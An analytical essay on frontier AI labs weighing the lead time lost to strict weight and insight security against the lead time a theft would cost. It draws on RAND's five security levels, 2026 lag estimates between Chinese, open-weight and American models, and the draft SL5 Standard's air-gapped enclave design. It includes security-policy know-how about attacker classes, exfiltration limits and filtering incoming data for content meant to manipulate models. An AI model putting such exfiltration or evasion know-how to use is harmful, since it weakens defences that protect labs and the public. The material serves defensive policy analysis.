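# Does strict security over AI model weights cost a leading lab more lead time than weight theft would?

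## The two losses being compared

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), compete on timing as much as on quality. A lab's lead is how many months ago it had the capability its closest rival has today. Theft can shorten that lead, because a rival that copies the leader's finished model no longer has to build its own. Strict security can shorten it too, because researchers get less done each month when they have fewer colleagues to consult and more permissions to ask for. A lab that wants to stay ahead has to judge which of the two would shorten its lead more, without knowing whether anyone will manage to steal anything.

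### Weights and insights

The obvious target for a thief is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The lab stores them as a file. In the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a finished model "a large file on a computer". He was right as far as running the model goes, because the same calculation on a copy of the numbers gives the same model. The owner keeps the original, and so may not notice the theft.

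*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, lists what a thief needs besides the weights: computing power for inference (running the trained model) and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. At the time, inference cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These are 2023 models and prices have changed since, but the gap between training and inference costs explains why theft is attractive. The thief also escapes the owner's monitoring and usage restrictions.

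Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, without the training code, the data or the people who will build the next one. The weights can still reveal some of the techniques behind the model, as RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out. These techniques are the other asset worth stealing. The study defines algorithmic insights as the novel methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new architecture, a better way of cleaning training data or a cheaper way of running the finished model. Because of better algorithms, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

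Stolen insights can help a thief train better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the method before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. It would have needed chips, data and engineers to do so, whereas stolen weights are useful to anyone who can run them.

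The two assets also differ enormously in size. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that a thief must move about 2 terabytes a month to take a frontier model's weights, but only about 1 kilobyte, a paragraph or two of text, to take a damaging share of a month's best ideas. (Dean calls this a factor of around a million, but his figures make it about two billion.) The kilobyte follows from his definition of a serious leak as a tenth of the ten most important kilobytes. Still, the ideas are almost certainly much smaller than the weights. Even Aschenbrenner, who thinks that labs could keep their ideas secret, grants that many of them would fit into a short conversation. Insight security, the protection of ideas, is therefore harder than weight security, the protection of the file, and it interferes more with daily work.

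### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 report also supplied the security scale used in this debate. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from frontier labs, government and the security industry, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined each security level by the class it should stop. The budgets below are for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Team | Duration | Budget |
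|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
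| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The same state can stand behind both of the last two rows. By RAND's account the top cyber powers can each run operations of the SL4 class more than a hundred times a year, and reserve the SL5 class for a handful of targets, so the level a lab needs depends on how badly somebody wants its file. Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a national AI project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with an AI project of its own, such as China. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across intellectual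 work.)

The definitions require less certainty at higher levels. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, whereas SL5 requires only that one could plausibly claim as much. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that labs would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities with limited connectivity and fixed software, but these are for running trained models, not for hundreds of people experimenting on unfinished ones. The experts disagreed widely about what the upper levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Any claim that a given set of measures amounts to SL4 or SL5 is therefore a matter of expert judgement.

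"Strict security" in this debate means SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to defend against states. Labs started well below them. Dean estimated, without an audit, that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their weights at SL2 at the end of 2024 and Google perhaps at SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define parallel levels for protecting ideas against the same five attackers. Each includes the weight protection required at the same level and adds to it. The top level also includes a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

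### A near-certain cost against an uncertain one

Strict security almost certainly shortens the leader's lead by months. The move to strict security causes a one-time delay, and the lab then loses a share of its research progress, the slowdown, in every month the regime is in force. For example, a lab that loses a tenth of its progress each month will, after a year, be 1.2 months behind where it would have been from the slowdown alone, even if no one ever tries to steal its weights.

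Theft, by contrast, may never happen. If it does, the number of months a rival gains depends on how far behind it was, whether it has the chips to use the model at scale, and how much of its advance it keeps after the leader builds better models. Security lowers the probability of theft but does not eliminate it, so a calculation has to weight the months at stake by the reduction in probability.

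There are few known cases from which to estimate the probability of theft. By 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. The press reports it cites concern Meta and the French company Mistral. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undetected for years, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare.

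RAND has not estimated the other loss either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly leave it to the labs to weigh an insight's value against the cost of protecting it. They consulted twenty experts, with most of the input dating from around a workshop in May 2025. Whether the experts stressed the need for strong measures or the expense, they mostly accepted both, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost.

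Security can save only the part of the lead that would not be lost in other ways. Rivals can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Researchers who change employers take ideas with them, and fast followers independently reproduce results soon after someone has shown they are possible.

### A company's lead and a country's

The answer depends on whose lead is being measured. An engineer who moves from one San Francisco lab to another and brings knowledge of a training trick reduces her old employer's lead but not the United States' lead over China. If one American lab tightens security and its domestic competitors do not, it immediately loses ground to them, but the country may lose little and protect something valuable.

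Situational Awareness describes this as a tragedy of the commons. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown might ruin a lab competing with others, but that the nation would be better off with a lead that grows at 90% of full speed than with no lead because everything was stolen. This comparison is lopsided because it sets security that works completely against openness that loses everything, and it assumes that a rival can immediately use whatever it takes. In cases between those extremes, the national interest also depends on numbers, though different ones from the company's.

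A company may also escape direct financial and reputational harm from a theft if the public never learns of it, as Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (early 2025). The company's users and national security would still suffer. Brundage adds that strict security could have drawbacks at the national level too, because many of the people American labs depend on are not US citizens, and rules that drove them abroad would damage the country as well as their employer.

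### The positions in the dispute

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead without security is worth nothing, because a rival could match years of work by copying a file. He conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not do much for China. The theft he feared most was that of a model able to do AI research, shortly before its owner could use it to speed up its own progress, since the thief could then use the copy in the same way and cancel even a long lead. He thought ideas needed protection sooner, because the labs were already working out the methods for such a model, and he estimated that these secrets were worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power. Much of this rests on one author's forecast that a thief could quickly turn stolen research capability into faster research. He also doubts that a private company could protect its weights well enough. Situational Awareness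 reports an unnamed security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme, China could probably still take the weights if it made the theft its first priority. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government must step in.

The same pessimism about private defences leads others to give up on them. "Security doomer" is Brundage's half-joking name for people who think that labs cannot protect AI systems against sophisticated state attackers, or could do it only by slowing research so much that the effort is not worth it. He names no adherent, so the view comes in his reconstruction, but he takes it seriously. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars and reached a site that Iran had gone to great lengths to secure. A lab that slowed down by, say,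 50%, or whose researchers left in annoyance for a competitor, would have thrown away the very advantage it set out to protect. (The 50% is a hypothetical, and Brundage thinks that most individual measures cost much less.)

The argument against strict security can rest on either of two claims, which need different evidence. Security might fail to prevent theft, in which case the lab loses lead time to both the slowdown and the theft. Or it might prevent theft but slow the lab down, and then the question is whether the slowdown loses more lead time than the theft would have.

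Brundage takes a middle position, arguing that labs can protect their weights but should accept that most of their ideas will get out. An algorithmic secret can be conveyed in a sentence or two, so guarding a large share of them would cost too much. But a secret is useful only once someone with enough chips has used it to produce better weights or make better use of existing ones. Weights are easier to protect because the files are large and almost nobody, including researchers, needs to read them directly to use the model. A lab could therefore keep them in something like a vault, with software and hardware that let only certain kinds and volumes of data through the cables, and require several people to approve any transfer. He points to the private keys behind internet encryption, which their holders guard successfully while billions of people rely on them every day.

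The limit on outgoing data is the weak spot. RAND's experts argued heatedly over it. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. They also disagreed on whether a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or less. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading lab interacted with weights in their daily research. If most of them could do the same work through a restricted interface, as Brundage believes, weight security would slow the lab fairly little. If they could not, his position is much closer to the doomers' than he thinks.

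Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the labs' safety practices, argues that companies do not plan to adopt SL5 because it would slow development and make any company that adopted it alone less competitive. When he wrote, their published policies aimed at SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI, and he doubted that they would follow even those. He estimates that preparing for SL5 would take at least a couple of years unless a lab spends prohibitive sums, so waiting would not solve the problem. He would like labs to build the ability to switch to SL5, and to say openly what security they would choose if they had no competitors. He says his figures are impressions from conversations with security people, but his argument about incentives does not depend on them. He adds that a lab has no good way to show outsiders how secure it is, so even if all the labs promised to tighten security,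 they would have reason to suspect one another of doing less than they promised.

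## Measuring the lead and how quickly followers replicate it

A rival that steals the leader's newest weights immediately catches up with the leader, so a rival seven months behind jumps forward by at most seven months. Later gains could be larger if the rival uses the model to speed up its own research, the case Aschenbrenner feared most. The rival would also have reached the stolen model's level eventually without the theft. Estimating how much lead time a theft would erase therefore requires knowing how long the lead is today and how fast followers close it on their own.

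### Reading a lag off a score

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as gap = D − T, where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model reached the same score. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. The formula does not account for how far ahead the newest model is, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

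Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. The gap in points gives a similar estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, available since March, scored six points more than K2.6. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six points amount to a little over five months. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to nearly eight points, or more than six and a half months, while the lag measured by release dates stayed at five.

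scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now, from a forward-looking one, the time the follower still needs to reach today's frontier. Theft would save the rival the forward-looking gap, and nobody can measure that until the rival gets there. The lag by date is a fair stand-in if the rival takes about as long over the stretch as the leader did. Just after the leader has made a large jump, it is probably too low.

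### The estimates published in 2026

Epoch AI has compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone may download, and Chinese models with American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trailed the American frontier in April. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for hacking.

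In July the two government institutes jointly examined Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores but gives no lag in months. The six-month lag often attributed to it comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who interpreted the results that way when he spoke to Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Some other figures have no published method, such as the one David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", gave in June, according to Briefs Finance's *Trump's Former AI Czar Says The U.S. Is Only Months Ahead* (2026).

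| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on a stricter test) | Measured |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | Measured |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 against American models, five domains | April 2026 | About 8 | Measured |
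| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 against closed models, hacking | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 | Measured |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Measured |
| McGuire, speaking to Froman | Kimi K3 against American models, hacking | July 2026 | About 6 | Expert reading of measured scores |
| Sacks, in Briefs Finance | China against the United States | June 2026 | 6 to 9 | Judgement |

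### Why the figures differ

The four-month figure in the first row comes from a lenient test. For every day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index on many resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model must instead have the higher central score, the average rises to six months. The average gap over the same period was eight points, which at 14 points a year is almost seven months. The two longer figures are better suited to a lab that wants to know when a rival will match its model rather than come within the margin of error.

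The choice of benchmarks matters even more. CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam marking, to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each benchmark task from the record of which models solved which tasks. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each additional 200 points of ability on the resulting scale triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds. V4's closest match among the leading American models was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

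DeepSeek's own report put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The institute's estimate of the lag was six months longer, and its test results show why. V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems (97% against 100%) and on a well-known public set of science questions (90% against 96%). It was much further behind on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate programs into other programming languages (44% against 78%), and on a semi-private set of abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). A test on which every strong model scores near the maximum cannot show who is ahead, and developers can tune their models towards tests they know. The institute committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it cannot have picked them afterwards to make V4 look worse.

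*How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern in other data, with public benchmarks understating the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also suggests that private tests may overstate the gap for Chinese open models. Testers may use outside hosting companies to keep their questions confidential, and a badly hosted model scores lower than it should. This is unlikely to explain the result for V4, because CAISI ran the model itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced one of the company's published scores.

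The lag also varies with the skill and the length of the task. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed, but only for progress up to February 2026. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI declines to predict whether open models will repeat them.

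Kimi K3 showed that estimates of the lead can differ widely even for a single model. When it was released on 16 July, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out in the first half of June, so the lag by the formula D − T was four to six weeks. K3 beat both American models on Arena's ranking for front-end coding. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflects these results. So does the view of Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, who said K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

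A week later, the joint assessment reached a different result. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best American models gained full control of the program on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. UK AISI and CAISI warn that K3's overall hacking score is less certain than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

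In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, because he expected its benchmark scores to overstate its practical performance. He also noted that K3's unofficial score on the Epoch index was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, which is evidence against the gap having suddenly closed. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from four American companies.

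The relevant gap also depends on who the rival is. Open-weight and Chinese models overlap only partly, though people often treat them as the same because most of the best open models now come from China. OpenAI and Google have released open models, Meta's Llama models were among the strongest in earlier years, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. For a lab that fears a Chinese state operation, the gap between Chinese and American models is the better measure, and most of the evidence puts it at six to eight months. The gap to open-weight models matters for a thief without a laboratory, such as a criminal group, which can download the best open model for free and gains only the difference in capability by stealing a better one.

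An American lab's closest rival is usually another American lab. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on the Epoch index in April 2026, compared with 156.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. A gap of about three points is equivalent to two or three months, and the error ranges overlap so much that even the order is doubtful. The lead over the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 was more than six and a half months. A lab that loses 1.2 months in a year to security, as in the example of a 10% slowdown, would lose about a sixth of its lead over China and about half of its lead over its American competitors.

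Sacks's figures show how estimates of the lead enter the political argument, but they are not measurements. In January 2025 he put the American lead at three to six months, as Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reported. PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* reported that he gave the same range that June. By June 2026 his estimate had grown to six to nine months, but he still argued that the lead was thin, and used the figure to warn that the United States could lose it if it regulated heavily.

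### The internal lead

All the measured figures above start from release dates, so they describe the public lead. But a thief inside the network can take whatever is on the servers, including unreleased models. Theft can therefore close the internal lead, measured by the leader's best unreleased model.

The internal lead can be calculated from the public lead and each lab's release delay. Suppose the leader releases a model *a* months after finishing it, the rival releases its own after *b* months, and the rival's newest release matches something the leader released L months earlier. The leader then had that capability L + *a* months before the rival's release, and the rival had it *b* months before, so the internal lead is L + *a* − *b*. If the public lead is seven months and the leader holds models back for three months and the rival for one, the internal lead is nine months. If the delays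 were swapped, it would be five. These delays are invented for illustration, because no one outside the labs knows the real ones.

There is evidence that American labs do delay releasing their best models. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low, in part because closed developers sometimes withhold their best systems out of caution, for business reasons or because of their competitors. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, as unreleased and without an index score. In the interview with McGuire, Froman said that the leading US companies were not releasing their most advanced models publicly.

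A lab can also release a model while withholding part of its ability. For the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions refuse more requests, so ordinary users see less hacking ability than the weights contain. Someone who stole the weights would get all of it, because those safeguards run on the developer's servers.

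Outsiders have few ways to tell how long a lab holds a model before release. The lab decides what to announce and when, and the delay varies between models with safety testing, the supply of chips for serving customers and the timing of competitors' launches. A model also has no clear completion date, because developers keep tuning it for weeks or months after the main training run. A copy taken early in that period would be worth less than the released product. Government institutes test some models before release but publish only part of what they find, and delays at Chinese labs are just as hard to measure. American labs probably have longer delays because they have more to withhold, so their internal lead is likely to exceed their public one by some months. That is a judgement, and the size of the difference is a guess.

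### What a month of lead amounts to

One way to convert a lead in months into a difference in capability is to use the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a lead of L months means that the leader's models handle tasks 2^(L/4) times as long. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. At that doubling rate, the leader's models would handle tasks about 3.1 times as long. If the leader's model could do a job that takes a person twelve hours, the rival's could do one that takes about four.

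The result is sensitive to the assumed pace. With a doubling time of seven months, the same lead would be a factor of 1.9, and with three months, a factor of 4.5. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, which he says trails by fewer months than earlier Chinese models did, although the months are "denser" now. On the Epoch index, the frontier has advanced by more than a point a month since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning training, compared with half a point a month for models without it. A lag that stays the same in months can therefore still become a larger gap in capability.

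### How followers replicate a result

A follower first learns from a leader's release that something works. Research on large models is expensive mainly because most ideas fail, and each failure uses chips and weeks of people's time. Once the leader demonstrates a result, the follower can concentrate on one direction instead of a dozen.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It described the approach in outline but did not publish the training recipe. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, together with its weights and an account of how it was trained. Open developers had taken much longer to reproduce GPT-4's abilities. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found a lag of more than a year on a coding benchmark for unusual machine-learning tasks. Sacks called R1 basically comparable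 to o1 at the time, but R1 did not catch up on that benchmark. On the Epoch index, DeepSeek's revised version of May 2025 scored 142.2, roughly equal to the 142.7 of the full o1, which OpenAI had released more than five months earlier, in December 2024.

The two cases probably differ because GPT-4's advance came largely from scale, while R1's came from a new training method. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, against about 8 × 10^23 for Llama 2, Meta's largest open model a few months later. DeepSeek could apply R1's method to DeepSeek-V3, a large model it already had. Epoch AI estimates 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for the revised R1, so the reasoning training added only about a fifth. A follower with a good base model can copy a new training method within months, but copying an advance that comes from a much larger training run requires the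 chips for a run of that size.

DeepSeek published R1's weights and methods, so other developers could start from them without repeating its work. Most Chinese companies release their best models in the same way. Once one follower catches up and publishes its model, the leader loses its advantage in that capability over everyone who can run the model.

The computing power needed for a given level of ability also falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, it would fall to about a sixth in 21 months. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of the computing power and scored higher on the Epoch index, 133 against 126.

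A more recent pair gives a much larger reduction. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, while GPT-5, less than six months older, scored 150.0 with 6.6 × 10^25. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, but the computing power differs by a factor of eleven, whereas the eight-month rate would predict 1.6. The GPT-4 pair implies that the computing power a follower needs to match a fixed level falls by a factor of about three each year, and the GPT-5 pair implies a factor of about 170. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, but a spread that wide suggests that followers do not catch up at a single rate. OpenAI had no reason to minimize the computing power it used to train GPT-5. Moonshot could use whatever others had published, and others had already spent the computing power behind any training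 material it drew from stronger models. K2.5's scores may also be partly due to familiarity with public benchmarks.

The same decline eventually gives people with very little computing power access to frontier ability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. By that measure, a stolen model loses most of its rarity in about a year, even for a thief who has only a good gaming PC.

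### Computing power as the main limit

Chinese developers seem to have enough talent, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours. They have less money, as the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Their biggest disadvantage is in chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and cites researchers who estimate that computing power alone would put Chinese models about 13 months behind. The observed lag is half that, which 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to distillation.

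A sixteenfold gap in computing power is four doublings, so a lag of 13 months works out to a little over three months for every halving of the follower's computing power. At that rate, a Chinese industry with four times its present chips would trail by about six and a half months without copying anyone. This estimate is rough because national totals include chips that serve customers as well as those that train models, and they don't show how the chips are divided among companies. The ratio also varies a good deal between individual models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about eleven times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5 but only about four times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though its figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.

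The compute gap also depends on decisions that no lab controls. Chinese firms have bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just below American export limits, some have used smuggled chips, and many rent capacity in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. By its figures, American chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. McGuire told Froman that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. He expects the American lead to grow over the next year. That may be right if Washington closes these routes, which he advocates.

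K3 also shows how a follower can use its chips to catch up for a while. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and thezvi attributes many of its gains to that size. He thinks Moonshot won't be able to make another such jump for some time. He also judges K3 closer to the frontier in post-training (the tuning after the main training run) than in pre-training (the main run, which uses most of the computing power). That fits the contrast between R1 and GPT-4.

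If followers depend this much on the leader's results, a slower leader also slows them down. A rival that only reproduces what the leader released seven months ago stays seven months behind however slowly the leader moves. A rival whose progress is entirely its own gains the full amount of the slowdown, which is 1.2 months a year if the leader slows by 10%. Chinese developers are somewhere in between. Chips alone would predict that they trail by 13 months, but the observed gap is six and a half, which is the best available hint that a good part of their speed comes from the leader's results. American competitors have comparable chips and their own research programmes, so they are much closer to gaining the full amount.

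## Estimating how much strict security slows research

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much strict security slows an AI lab. The public evidence is lists of security measures, a few judgements by people in or near the labs, and some hypothetical numbers. The lists are the most useful because they show where researchers would lose time, and a simple model can estimate how much that lost time would slow progress.

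Switching to strict security causes a one-off delay because a lab has to rebuild its tools, relocate machines and people, and wait for background checks. If this takes six months and research runs at 80% of its usual pace in the meantime, the lab loses 1.2 months of research. A lab that locks down only for the three months before a launch incurs this full delay but little of the ongoing monthly slowdown. Over three years, the ongoing slowdown matters far more than the switching delay.

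How much strict security slows a lab also depends on the security it already has. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. A lab that meets SL3 has already taken on part of the slowdown.

### Where the time goes

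Brundage points out that when a lab gives fewer employees access to its weights, some employees find it harder to contribute. The number affected depends on the work they do. Employees who query a model or fine-tune it on new examples can use an interface that doesn't expose the weights, but those who track down numerical errors in training runs or study a model's internals usually need direct access. Dean's figure of about 1,000 employees who handled weights at a leading lab includes both groups, and he doesn't give a breakdown.

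Approvals slow research mainly by making researchers wait. Suppose an experiment takes five days from idea to result, and a reviewer then needs a day to read the code before it runs. The researcher finishes five experiments in the time six used to take, a loss of 17%. She can do other work during some of the wait, which reduces the loss. But in much research each result suggests the next experiment, and there she loses the full day.

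An air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside, cuts researchers off from services they use many times a day. They can't look up an error message, install a software library or join a video call from the machine they work on. Somebody has to check papers, code and data before copying them in. Some of the slowdown comes in the first months, while the lab builds internal copies of services it used to rent, but researchers still have to wait for imports after that.

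Restrictions on outside software lengthen that queue. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for protecting ideas. At the third, labs would audit the third-party code they depend on, freeze the versions they use, and copy outside repositories only into separate environments. Useful machine-learning tools appear all the time, so frozen versions soon become outdated. A lab can write its own replacements, but that takes engineers' time, and the result may be less secure than the original. Many of the flaws in a popular public package have already been found by its thousands of users, while a new internal tool has been tested by only a few dozen.

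At the fourth level, labs also give up AI code assistants that run on other companies' servers. A frontier lab can run its own model inside the isolated network, so it loses only the advantage that the best competing model has over its own. A smaller developer with no strong model of its own would lose much more.

Compartments restrict each project's information to the people working on it, so fewer people look at each problem and teams unknowingly repeat one another's failed experiments. At the fifth level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this particularly difficult in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The loss probably grows with time, because each month adds results that would otherwise have spread through the lab.

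Background checks mostly cause a one-off loss. Recruits wait for them, some employees fail or refuse them, and others resign because they dislike the rules. But the loss lasts when researchers leave for good or hiring slows. Brundage thinks that requiring everyone to hold a government clearance isn't viable, because the American labs depend on so many foreigners.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the most detailed public design for research under strict security. It describes an air-gapped network with smaller, more heavily guarded networks inside it. Members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and datacentre operators, wrote the draft. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on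 within six months of deciding to. Nobody has tested whether six months is enough.

The outer network can span several sites, including offices in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines. It contains the weight enclaves, which hold the protected models' weights. All work that needs the weights directly takes place in these enclaves, including training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively in it. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second.

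This division is meant to keep daily work fast. Researchers use the models from the outer network through an interface, and they can try out code there without full human review if it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. The main intended use is for a model in an enclave to design and write experiments, which then run outside it. Most of the reviewing and signing therefore applies to the small amount of code that touches weights.

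The same draft contains several rules that could slow research a great deal. All computers on the network, and all the places from which people use it, must be in physically hardened rooms without windows, wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances, which the draft describes as one for custodians of the weights, may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including those with the second-highest clearance, needs a continuous escort from that top group. If several hundred researchers had to work in such rooms every day, a lab would have to put nearly all of them through the most demanding vetting or assign a large number of people to escort duty. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how much this would slow research. Taken literally, the access rule may slow it more than any other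 rule in the draft, and I expect labs would fight it.

Incoming data has to wait in a separate staging area while software checks it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. People then review some or all of what the software flags. The drafters admit that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem. A strict filter will stop many harmless files and lengthen the queue, while loosening it will let attacks through.

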